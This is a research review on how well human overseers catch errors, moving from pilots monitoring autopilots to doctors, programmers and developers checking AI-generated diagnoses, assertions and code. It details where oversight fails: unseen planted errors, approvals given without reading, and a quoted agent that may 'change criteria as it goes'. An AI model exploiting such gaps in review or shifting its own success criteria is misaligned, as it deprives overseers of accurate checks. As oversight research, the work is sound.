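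Berman observed 67 cases in which pilots failed to monitor the aircraft's state or position, often looking elsewhere as the autopilot began a turn or levelled off. The autopilot usually did what it should, so there was no error to catch. These cases show that overseers stop watching reliable automation outside the laboratory too, but not how many failures they would have missed. Simulator studies that track pilots' eyes while the autopilot changes mode test this more directly.

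### Why most errors end harmlessly

Crews trap few deviations, but most deviations have no discernible consequences, which may help explain why airline flying is so safe. Dismukes and Berman examined the outcomes of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. They found that 460 (89%) had no discernible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft into a state that the crew then had to detect and correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system. In the 1999 audits, 85% of errors were inconsequential.

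The reason is that several safeguards cover the same danger, so a missed check does harm only when something else has also gone wrong. If a pilot forgets the 1,000-foot call, the autopilot still levels off. If someone has set the wrong altitude, a controller may notice, and if the controller doesn't, the collision-avoidance system may still keep the aircraft clear of others.

Suppose a crew sets the wrong altitude once in 1,000 flights and skips the check on a third of flights. If these were independent, they would coincide once in 3,000 flights. They probably coincide more often, because a rushed crew is more likely both to make the mistake and to skip the check. Berman and Dismukes saw pilots drop monitoring when they were busiest and needed it most.

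In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight preparations and again on two checklists. When the cabin-altitude warning sounded, they seem to have mistaken it for a different alarm, and they kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen. All 121 people on board died. On one of Berman's flights, also in a 737, the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and the crew missed the error on two later checklists that included the setting.

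## Where pilots look, and why looking is not noticing

An eye tracker measures where pilots look far more precisely than Berman could from the jump seat. It also doesn't rely on pilots' descriptions of their own scanning, which tend to reflect how they think they ought to scan. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviews about two dozen studies that tracked airline pilots' eyes in simulators.

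### From eye movements to measurements

Some eye trackers are glasses, and others are cameras fixed in front of the pilot. For *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues used one camera and two infrared lamps in a Boeing 737 simulator. The system recorded the pilot's gaze direction 60 times a second, and software worked out which of eight parts of the cockpit, called areas of interest, the pilot was looking at. An area of interest can be a whole screen or a single item on it, such as the airspeed scale.

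A pilot's eyes rest on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another, and the brain suppresses visual processing during the jump. Dwell time is how long the eyes stay within one area, and studies usually report it as a share of the total time. Researchers can also measure how long it has been since a pilot last viewed a display, or whether the pilot looked at it within a set time of a change, such as 20 seconds.

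An instrument's share of dwell time doesn't show how long the pilot goes without looking at it. Suppose a pilot looks at the airspeed four times in a minute, for half a second each time. That is 2 seconds, or about 3% of the minute, however the looks are spaced. If they are evenly spaced, the pilot looks about every 15 seconds, but if all four come in the first ten seconds, the airspeed could fall for 50 seconds without the pilot looking at it.

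### False modes in a 747 simulator

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to study how well pilots monitor automation. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, described the set-up before the team had analysed the data. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each participant was the pilot flying, while an experimenter played the other pilot. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded how they handled a series of awkward events, and afterwards tested their knowledge of the automation.

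In three of the events, one during the climb and two during the descent, the experimenters made the main display show a mode annunciation that did not belong in that phase of flight. The false label stayed up for several minutes while the aircraft flew exactly as before, so the label was the only sign that anything was wrong.

Mumaw and colleagues found that eleven pilots looked at the first false annunciation, ten at the second and ten at the third. In those 31 cases, only one pilot called out the mode as wrong. It isn't clear how many of the other pilots never looked, because the eye tracker did not always capture usable data. The study's dwell times, for example, come from 17 of the 20 pilots.

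Mumaw and colleagues offer two explanations for why the pilots didn't mention the label. They may have looked at it without taking it in, or they may have read it correctly but not known the modes well enough to see that it was out of place. Some may also have noticed and kept quiet, as pilots often do on real flights. That would have been reasonable, since the aircraft was flying correctly and a strange label in a simulator could be a glitch.

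Another event in the same flight makes these charitable readings less likely. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the altitude and does not start the descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes an extra step. This time the label was genuine, and ignoring it had consequences. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent was due. Nine others looked at the label and did nothing, and for the remaining seven the eye tracker recorded no fixation or lost the data. Even if all four pilots who acted had looked at the label, only 4 of the 13 who looked would have acted on it.

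Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why the aircraft had stayed level. So at least some of them had looked at the evidence without grasping what it meant for the flight, rather than noticing the problem and keeping quiet about it.

Pilots can also be slow to notice when the aircraft itself is not flying as intended. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), an experimenter deliberately triggered the vertical speed mode during an approach, which made the aircraft descend too steeply. Ten of 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path.

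### How often pilots check the mode

The pilots in the 747 study spent about 2.5% of their time looking at mode annunciations, in glances that averaged 0.40 seconds. They spent 31% of their time on the main flight display as a whole and 25% on the navigation map.

Over an hour, 2.5% comes to 90 seconds, or about 225 short glances, one every 16 seconds on average. More worryingly, mode changes seem to have had little effect on whether the pilots looked. When a mode changes, a green box surrounds the new label for ten seconds. Even so, the pilots failed to look at it within 20 seconds after 34% of the changes they had made themselves, 31% of expected automatic changes and 40% of less expected ones.

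If someone glanced at the labels at random moments, once every 16 seconds on average, about 29% of 20-second periods would pass without a glance (e^(−20/16) ≈ 0.29). The pilots did no better than that. The comparison is approximate because their glances were probably not spread evenly over the flight, but it provides no evidence that the green box drew their eyes.

Other studies found higher shares, partly because they measured different things:

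- Huettig, Anders and Tautz (1999) tracked the pilot flying in an Airbus A340 simulator and found that mode annunciations took 4.7% of fixation time on average.
- Dill and Young (2015) found a figure of about 12% in a NASA simulator, but this is the share of the flight during which at least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciations. The pilot monitoring looked about every 4 seconds and the pilot flying about every 9.5.
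- Lefrancois and colleagues (2018) found 16% for each pilot during go-arounds in an Airbus A320 simulator, but only 3% to 4% during take-off.

Sarter concludes that pilots prefer instruments that show what the aircraft is doing, such as its speed and altitude, over mode annunciations. This is somewhat reasonable, since a wrong mode matters only through its effect on the aircraft. But a mode annunciation can show a problem before those instruments do. In the VNAV ALT event, the speed and altitude were correct until the aircraft should have started down.

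### Looking at the right evidence

Some errors show only when pilots compare displays. Van Dijk, van de Merwe and Zon (2011) had six crews fly an Airbus-style simulator in which the captain's and first officer's airspeed readings slowly drifted apart. Each reading could look plausible on its own. Crews that spent less time cross-checking the other pilot's display took longer to discover the fault.

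Zaal and colleagues had 19 first officers act as pilot monitoring, without telling them that the study was about monitoring. A captain working with the researchers made scripted mistakes. In one case, the captain asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots, although its limit was 170. A good monitor would wait to set the flaps until the aircraft had slowed down. Other challenges came from air traffic control, such as a shortcut that made it hard to reach the next point at the required speed and altitude.

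Zaal and colleagues analysed eye movements for four of the 15 challenges. Pilots who dealt with a challenge successfully seemed to look more at the display most relevant to it, and they switched between the flight display and the navigation map as the problem required. Unsuccessful pilots showed no clear shift in where they looked.

Looking in the right place probably helps pilots catch errors, but neither study proves it. A pilot who already suspects that the airspeed is wrong will look at it more, so the extra looking could be a result of catching the error as well as a cause.

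### What a look proves

Gaze is therefore much better evidence of a miss than of a catch. Suppose a wrong altitude appears on a display and the crew has 30 seconds to deal with it. A pilot who last looked at the display ten seconds before the error appeared, and didn't look again within those 30 seconds, probably missed it. A pilot who did look could have caught the error, but the recording can't show whether they did. A program that counted every look at a false annunciation in the 747 study as a catch would have reported 31 catches, although only one pilot gave any sign of having noticed.

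A look at the display is relevant only if it comes after the error appears and early enough to help. An analyst therefore has to know when the error appeared and where the evidence was. Both are easy to establish with a planted mode annunciation, but harder with a report that is wrong because it leaves something out.

Pilots may also notice a change without looking directly at it. They can see some things from the corner of the eye, especially movement, such as a rapidly changing airspeed scale, and they can hear a colleague's warning or a controller's question. They can also use touch. A pilot in one of Sarter's focus groups keeps a hand on the throttle levers during an approach, because on Boeing aircraft the levers move as the autothrottle works. Through the levers, the pilot notices that the aircraft is leaving its vertical path "almost before" seeing it on the instruments.

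Pilots can also infer a mode without looking. In *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs* (2006), Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tracked six crews over 12 simulated flights. Airline policy was to look at each mode change and then call it out, but in 114 of the 146 call-outs, the pilot had not yet looked at the annunciation. Someone who has just pressed a button usually knows which mode should follow, so most of these call-outs were probably correct. But a pilot who announces the expected mode without checking will also announce it when the automation does something else. An observer in the jump seat who heard a correct call-out would assume the pilot had been monitoring the mode.

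Finally, the tracker can miss a look. In the same experiment, the researchers had fixation data for only 418 of 521 mode changes. Mumaw and colleagues also question whether trackers are precise enough to assign fixations to areas as small as a mode label. A pilot who seems not to have looked at a label may have done so while the tracker recorded the gaze a few centimetres away.

### Why the mind does not follow the eyes

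Mumaw and Billman argue that trainers and researchers should not use eye tracking as their only measure of attention or awareness. A pilot can look at an instrument while thinking about a holiday, as Casner and Schooler's work on mind-wandering suggests, or while attending to something that isn't visual, such as a complicated radio instruction.

People can miss things in a scene even when they are concentrating on it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half did not notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Mumaw and Billman think it can happen when pilots check the flaps before take-off and see the setting they expect, and they give the crash of Spanair flight 5022 as an example.

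In more extreme cases, a person becomes so absorbed in one understanding of events that they miss even obvious signals. Mumaw and Billman mention crashes in which disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while an alarm repeated "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds. Sarter describes a milder case from a French simulator study. The pilot flying was busy setting the altitude and heading on the autopilot's control panel and did not notice the aircraft climbing well past its target of 2,500 feet, even when the other pilot said they were passing 3,000.

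Mumaw and Billman propose combining gaze data with other evidence, so that researchers can tell whether a pilot failed to look, notice, understand or act. They suggest recording what pilots say and do, how the aircraft performs, and what pilots know about the automation. They regard appropriate control actions as perhaps the "gold standard", because a pilot who takes the right action has probably noticed and understood the problem.

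But pilots knowingly let many errors pass, so a pilot who doesn't act on an error may still have noticed it. Asking pilots directly has drawbacks too. Researchers can hide the displays mid-flight and ask for the current altitude or mode, but pilots who expect such questions may start monitoring to answer them. If researchers wait until the end of the flight, pilots may have forgotten what they noticed.

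Diez and colleagues (2001) used the interruption method with five Boeing 777 pilots, stopping each simulated flight six times. The pilots remembered speed, altitude and position quite accurately. They could usually say that some automatic mode was engaged, but often not which one. They also tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at items they later recalled correctly.

### Looking for signs of noticing

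If people look longer at what they notice, fixation length might help distinguish noticing from mere looking. Five pilots are far too few to establish that, and a long look can have other causes. In Dill and Young's study, pilots rarely looked at the mode annunciations for more than eight seconds, and when they did, they seemed unsure what the label meant. Skilled pilots may also need less time to read an instrument, so a short look could mean either inattention or expertise.

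A more ambitious idea is to measure microsaccades, the tiny involuntary eye movements people make while fixating on something. Sarter reports that they become more frequent when a task demands close visual attention and less frequent when it demands more mental effort. Some researchers have therefore proposed using them to check whether people notice what they are looking at.

These two effects could work against each other in an overseer. Someone who spots an odd value may look at it more closely and also start thinking hard about it, and it is not obvious what the combined effect would be. The measurement also needs a tracker that records about 1,200 times a second, 20 times the rate of the one in Zaal and colleagues' simulator. Sarter considers the approach unproven. (Many trackers also record pupil size, which researchers use mainly to estimate mental effort.)

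Researchers can also look at what the eyes do after the error. Dehais and colleagues (2015) gave pilots an "automation surprise", in which the automation unexpectedly kept them from meeting a flight-path target. Pilots who noticed it shifted towards short fixations and frequent jumps, which the researchers associate with searching for information. In van Dijk and colleagues' airspeed experiment, too, the order in which crews looked at the displays became less predictable after the fault appeared.

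This is closer to evidence that a pilot has caught an error, because a pilot who had noticed nothing would have no reason to start searching. But other things can disturb a scan. Vine and colleagues (2015) gave airline pilots an engine failure just after take-off, and those who felt more threatened by it scanned more randomly and flew worse. All of them presumably knew about the failure, so the differences reflected how they reacted to it. A program that used disordered scanning to detect noticing would have to rule out stress and a heavy workload.

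Researchers have also looked for sequences of fixations that distinguish pilots who monitor well. Haslbeck and Zhang (2017) had 51 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Most returned to the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, between looks at other instruments. Others moved their gaze around the instruments in a triangle. Among the short-haul pilots, those who used the triangle stayed closer to the runway's centreline. Mumaw and colleagues point out that this may be because the triangle included more looks at the heading, which was useful in the simulated crosswind.

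No single scan pattern seems to be best in general. In one study of approaches flown by hand, the four best pilots out of 20 spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator. In a study of approaches flown with automation, pilots who wrongly continued an unstable approach also looked at the attitude indicator for longer than those who went around. A more thorough search isn't necessarily better either. When Brams and colleagues (2018) asked pilots and novices to find malfunctions on an instrument panel, the poorer performers searched more exhaustively. Almost all the research on scan sequences covers the few instruments on the main flight display, which is only part of what a crew has to monitor.

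A person's gaze can be a very good indicator of the job they are doing. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* describes a program that identified with 97% accuracy which pilot was flying and which was monitoring. It relied mainly on how often and how long each person looked at a tracking task, and had no information about whether either pilot had understood what they saw.

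It might do less well in an ordinary cockpit with the autopilot on. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the gaze of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the crews switched from manual flight to the autopilot, both pilots looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display. Jarvis points out that they did not seem to be dividing the work. During manual flight, for example, the pilot monitoring could have watched the navigation display more closely while the pilot flying concentrated on attitude.

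### Eye tracking in pilot training

Even a record of where a pilot looked is useful to an instructor. Instructors sit behind the crew, run the simulator and act as air traffic control, so they can't easily see where the pilots are looking. Li and colleagues (2020) showed eye-tracking recordings to 19 instructors. Most thought the recordings gave them enough specific information to help with debriefings, and some said they had spotted mistakes they would otherwise have overlooked.

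There is less evidence that such feedback improves flying. Lefrancois and colleagues (2021) showed seven airline pilots their own eye movements and those of very accurate pilots. The seven then monitored and flew better on a manual approach than seven others who had not received this instruction.

Qantas was the first airline to build an eye tracker into a full flight simulator, for its Boeing 787-9. But as of early 2024, Sarter knew of no airline that used eye tracking regularly in training, and of no US airline that used it in training at all. In November 2023, she interviewed representatives of two large airlines outside the United States that were experimenting with it. The representatives mentioned the cost, the difficulty of fitting the equipment into simulators, and the amount of data instructors would have to interpret. Head-up displays, which project flight data onto a transparent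 screen in front of the pilot, were also a problem because a tracker can't distinguish reading the data from looking through the screen at the runway.

One of the two airlines hoped to find rules linking gaze to performance, such as looking at the airspeed four to seven times during the final approach. Such rules may suit a manoeuvre that varies little, but they are less promising for catching unexpected errors, because the successful pilots in Zaal and colleagues' study changed where they looked to suit the problem. Zaal and colleagues question how far anyone can identify set fixation patterns in advance and train pilots to follow them.

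## How often people catch errors made by AI systems

People who oversee an AI system usually have to decide whether to accept a finished piece of work, such as a diagnosis or a block of code, rather than scan instruments.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, one group was offered error-free suggestions, while the other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had put clinically significant mistakes. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning.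 The group with flawed suggestions scored 14 percentage points lower, and the share of its top diagnoses that were correct was 18.3 points lower.

So trained doctors missed some of the planted errors, but these scores don't show how many. They also don't measure the harm from wrong advice alone, because the other group could rely on correct advice and neither group worked without AI.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compares physicians' answers with and without AI help. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from CORA, a system built on a language model, and could change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so CORA's wrong answers were the model's own.

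Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Working back from the study's counts, the 736 decisions divide as follows:

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

Physicians did better with CORA overall, but on the questions it got wrong, they did worse than they had alone. Some of the 61 wrong final answers in the last column may not be missed errors, because a physician could have rejected CORA's answer and chosen a different wrong one.

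The physicians didn't simply defer to CORA. When they were initially wrong and CORA was right, they ended up with the right answer 64% of the time. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they gave up their answer 35% of the time.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously, although the researchers asked them to make the two judgments independently.

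The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a larger effect on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

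| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison, too, is with correct suggestions, which may have helped. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

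*AI Consilium* also describes a more encouraging 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone, as they should have if the doctors had reliably caught the AI's errors without adding their own.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors were still reasoning for themselves, but the comparison doesn't measure whether they noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

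### Programmers judging AI-written checks

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest catch rate in software. The study tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of whom were professionals. Each programmer saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion about its result. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true and raises an error if it isn't. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and the experimenters selected one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions.

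The programmers caught 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is slightly better than guessing. The invented overseer who caught 60% of flawed outputs with 5% false alarms had a d′ of 1.9.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Its assertion is incorrect because it doesn't account for a number appearing twice in the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns 1, but the assertion requires 1, 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the error.

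On a function for matching parentheses, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one, so the first figure is not good evidence that they recognized the error. Each percentage comes from only about 14 answers.

The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the misses. More experienced programmers did no better, unlike the radiologists. Plain-English explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, and explanations that left something out made people more confident than no explanation did. Programmers took 123 seconds on average when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 when they accepted one.

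Kaufman and colleagues did not test assertions written by people, so people's errors might have been just as hard to spot. The language models they used are also several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones may be subtler.

### How developers review in practice

Participants in an experiment know that their job is to judge each output, whereas developers at work decide for themselves how much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks on their own.

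The developers rarely watched an agent work and mostly reviewed what it had produced. Instead of reading the code, many read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One had released a feature written in Go, a language the developer had not known a month earlier, and commented, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

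Others were stricter. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews covered 17 people, 12 of them at the same company, which is too narrow a sample to establish how common either habit is.

In surveys, people often report verifying AI-written code, but their checks can be minimal. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI-written code before using it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of scientists said they ran the code and checked that it worked without errors, 19.4% read it, and 2.8% used a set of tests. Running a program once will expose a crash but may not reveal a silent defect, such as a formula that gives a plausible but wrong number.

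Developers seem aware that errors in AI-written code are hard to catch. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), reviewers reported checking AI-written changes more defensively, for example by asking for smaller changes, but not using a wider range of checks overall.

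Project records also suggest that code review is declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of changes with traceable AI involvement than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, developers closed most changes made jointly by a person and an AI without explicit review.

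Checking AI output is also tiring. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks, with or without an AI assistant. With the assistant, participants finished faster, wrote more correct code and had a lower workload. But stress and fatigue increased from task to task, and "verification load" partly explained the increase. The researchers estimated this load from signs such as failed runs, rewriting, pauses and switching back and forth.

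*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that people reacted more slowly when they used AI to understand code, which the researchers interpret as a sign of heavier mental workload. The effect persisted in a later quiz without the AI. Neither experiment measured how many more errors tired people miss. But in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported fatigue from a growing review burden, and the researchers link this burden to shallow and missed reviews.

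### Twice the output, no more reversions

If reviewers were letting many more serious errors through, companies should be undoing more of their code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was happening among 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged, or accepted, per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

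The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

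People were examining less of the code, and quality did not suddenly drop afterward. This weakens the most pessimistic expectations, but it isn't evidence that people were catching the AI's errors. The AI reviewers may have taken over that work, the AI-written code may have had few serious defects, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead to reversions.

Reversions are also an incomplete count of the errors that reviewers missed. Before a reversion can happen, somebody has to notice the defect, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it:

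reversions = defects that got through × share noticed later × share undone rather than repaired

If 40 defects get through in every 1,000 changes, and people later notice half of them and undo half of those, there are 10 reversions. If 80 get through, but fewer people read the code and they notice only a quarter, undoing half of those still gives 10. Defects that nobody notices don't lead to reversions, so the figure looks better than it should.

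He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions and quick fixes don't capture all defects, service incidents, or code that is becoming hard to maintain. They also can't rule out that the company's AI label is applied more often to safer changes. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

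### What carries over from the cockpit

There are decades of research on cockpits but not on AI oversight, so it is useful to know how far the cockpit results apply. Competing tasks probably cause people to miss things in both settings. Pilots missed more altitude callouts while they were talking or operating equipment, and code reviewers also have other work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

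Time pressure can make careful checking impossible even when overseers have no other duties. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Another shared problem is that the errors give few visible signs. In the 747 simulator, the only sign that anything was wrong was the false mode label. An incorrect assertion likewise looks much like a correct one. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study tended to do better when they could compare an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, because a missing requirement then stood out.

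Pilots and code reviewers also leave records of checks that may not have happened. Pilots often called out a mode before looking at it. When a code reviewer approves a change without comment, the approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. At He and colleagues' company, about half of pull requests received no human review beyond such an approval.

It is less certain that the rarity of failures will matter in the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as AI systems improve, the remaining errors become rarer, inspectors miss a larger share of them, and checking can become more expensive. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. But the laboratory evidence on rarity was mixed, and the experiments with doctors and programmers hardly test the idea because errors in them were common. CORA was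 wrong in 12.5% of decisions, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and half of the assertions were wrong. If rarity matters, people overseeing a system that errs once in 1,000 outputs will catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

### Where the cockpit figures are too hopeful

In several audits, airline crews responded to about half of their errors. On the flights Berman studied, crews or others caught half of the mistakes made in operating the automation. Pilots have several advantages over people overseeing AI, which suggests that those people would do worse.

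Most importantly, pilots can usually know the right answer. At a given point in a flight, the cleared altitude has one correct value and only certain modes make sense. A long report or a large code change has no such reference value, so the reviewer may have to redo much of the work to check it. The standard can also shift. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes a developer who has to make sure that an agent doesn't "make up criteria or change criteria as it goes".

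Pilots also hold licences and practise on the type of aircraft they fly. No similar requirement stops a developer from accepting code in an unfamiliar language. Gaube and colleagues point out that an AI system's effectiveness can change over time, so what overseers learn about its weaknesses may go out of date.

Language models give reasons for believing their answers, whereas an autopilot gives none for believing that it is in the right mode. Chanda and colleagues' physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Pilots also start with a flight plan that they can compare with what the autopilot does. The physicians could make a similar comparison because they answered each question before seeing CORA's answer. Someone who reads the AI's answer first may have no view of their own to compare it with, so people may do even worse in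 everyday use than the physicians did in that study.

An airline crew has a second person whose job is to monitor, and many errors soon noticeably change the aircraft's speed or path. By contrast, many AI outputs have one reviewer or none, and a defect with no obvious symptoms can remain in a program for years.

### Where they are too gloomy

Some of the cockpit figures understate how well people can catch errors. Berman's 18% covers every small deviation from procedure, including many that pilots made deliberately or noticed and let pass. It is therefore a poor guide to how often a reviewer would overlook a serious error in a document they had to approve.

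Reviewers can also use tools that a crew in flight lacks. They can run the code, write a test for a suspicious case, ask a different AI system to check the work, or ask for a large change in smaller pieces. They can often undo a mistake after accepting it, whereas a pilot can't undo flying through an altitude limit. These tools help only if reviewers use them and the tools don't miss the same errors as the AI. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied let the agent write its own tests, which may leave out the same case that the code does.

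Above all, a reviewer can usually stop and think, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while its crew works out what is wrong. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, programmers spent about 26 seconds longer on the incorrect assertions they caught than on the incorrect ones they accepted. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-authored code changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, and drew about 9% more human comments, than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

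## What heart rate, pupil size and workload measures show

Body sensors can record an overseer continuously, even when there is nothing to call out or click. Their recordings can be used to estimate general states such as workload, mental fatigue and engagement. Workload is the share of mental capacity that a task takes up, mental fatigue is the weariness that builds up during a long or demanding task and goes away with rest, and engagement is how closely someone is attending to the task. These states usually last for minutes or hours, whereas an overseer can notice an error in a moment.

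### What each sensor records

| Measure | Usual interpretation | How quickly it changes | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises with stress and mental effort | Within seconds | Movement, posture, talking, caffeine, time of day |
| Heart rate variability | Falls with stress and heavy workload | Over a minute or more, because it takes many beats to calculate | Breathing, age, fitness |
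| Pupil size | Grows with mental effort, shrinks with fatigue | In about a second | Light, emotion, curiosity, age |
| EEG rhythms | Shift with workload, fatigue and attention | Within a few seconds | Blinks, muscle activity, sleepiness, switching between tasks |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | Rises at the front of the brain with mental effort | Over several seconds | Heartbeat, breathing, head movement, sunlight |

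Electrodes on the chest pick up each heartbeat, giving both heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the intervals between beats vary. Both measures respond to arousal of any kind, including nervousness. They have been less useful for more specific purposes. Their detection of pilots' own errors in flight was close to chance, and they showed no effect in people supervising a coding agent.

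An eye tracker's camera measures the pupil, which is between about 2 and 8 mm wide. Light affects its width most, and mental effort has a smaller effect. Daydreaming can also widen the pupil.

EEG picks up brain rhythms of different speeds, and the most important here are theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (8 to about 13). Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, or fNIRS, shines light through the skull and measures how much comes back to a detector about 3 cm away. Blood with oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood without it, and active parts of the brain draw in more oxygenated blood. The light reaches only the outer 1 to 2 cm of the brain.

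*A Systematic Literature Review of Operator State Detection using Physiological Measures* (Duffy and Feltman, 2022), prepared for the US Army, covers 32 studies, most of them in simulators. Seventeen used EEG, 14 used heart measures and nine tracked the eyes. Duffy and Feltman consider EEG and eye measures the most promising, but many samples were small and the results varied widely. In one flight-simulator study of 21 people, the accuracy of programs that classified workload ranged from 46% to 100%.

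### Overloaded or tired?

*Windows into the mind* (Hamann and Carstengerdes, 2026) describes an attempt at the German Aerospace Center to measure pilots' workload separately from other states such as fatigue. In the textbook pattern, a heavier workload strengthens theta brain waves at the front of the head and weakens alpha waves further back. Fatigue strengthens both, so during long periods of hard work the two effects on alpha can cancel out. A system that looked for the textbook pattern might then offer no help to a pilot who was both overloaded and exhausted.

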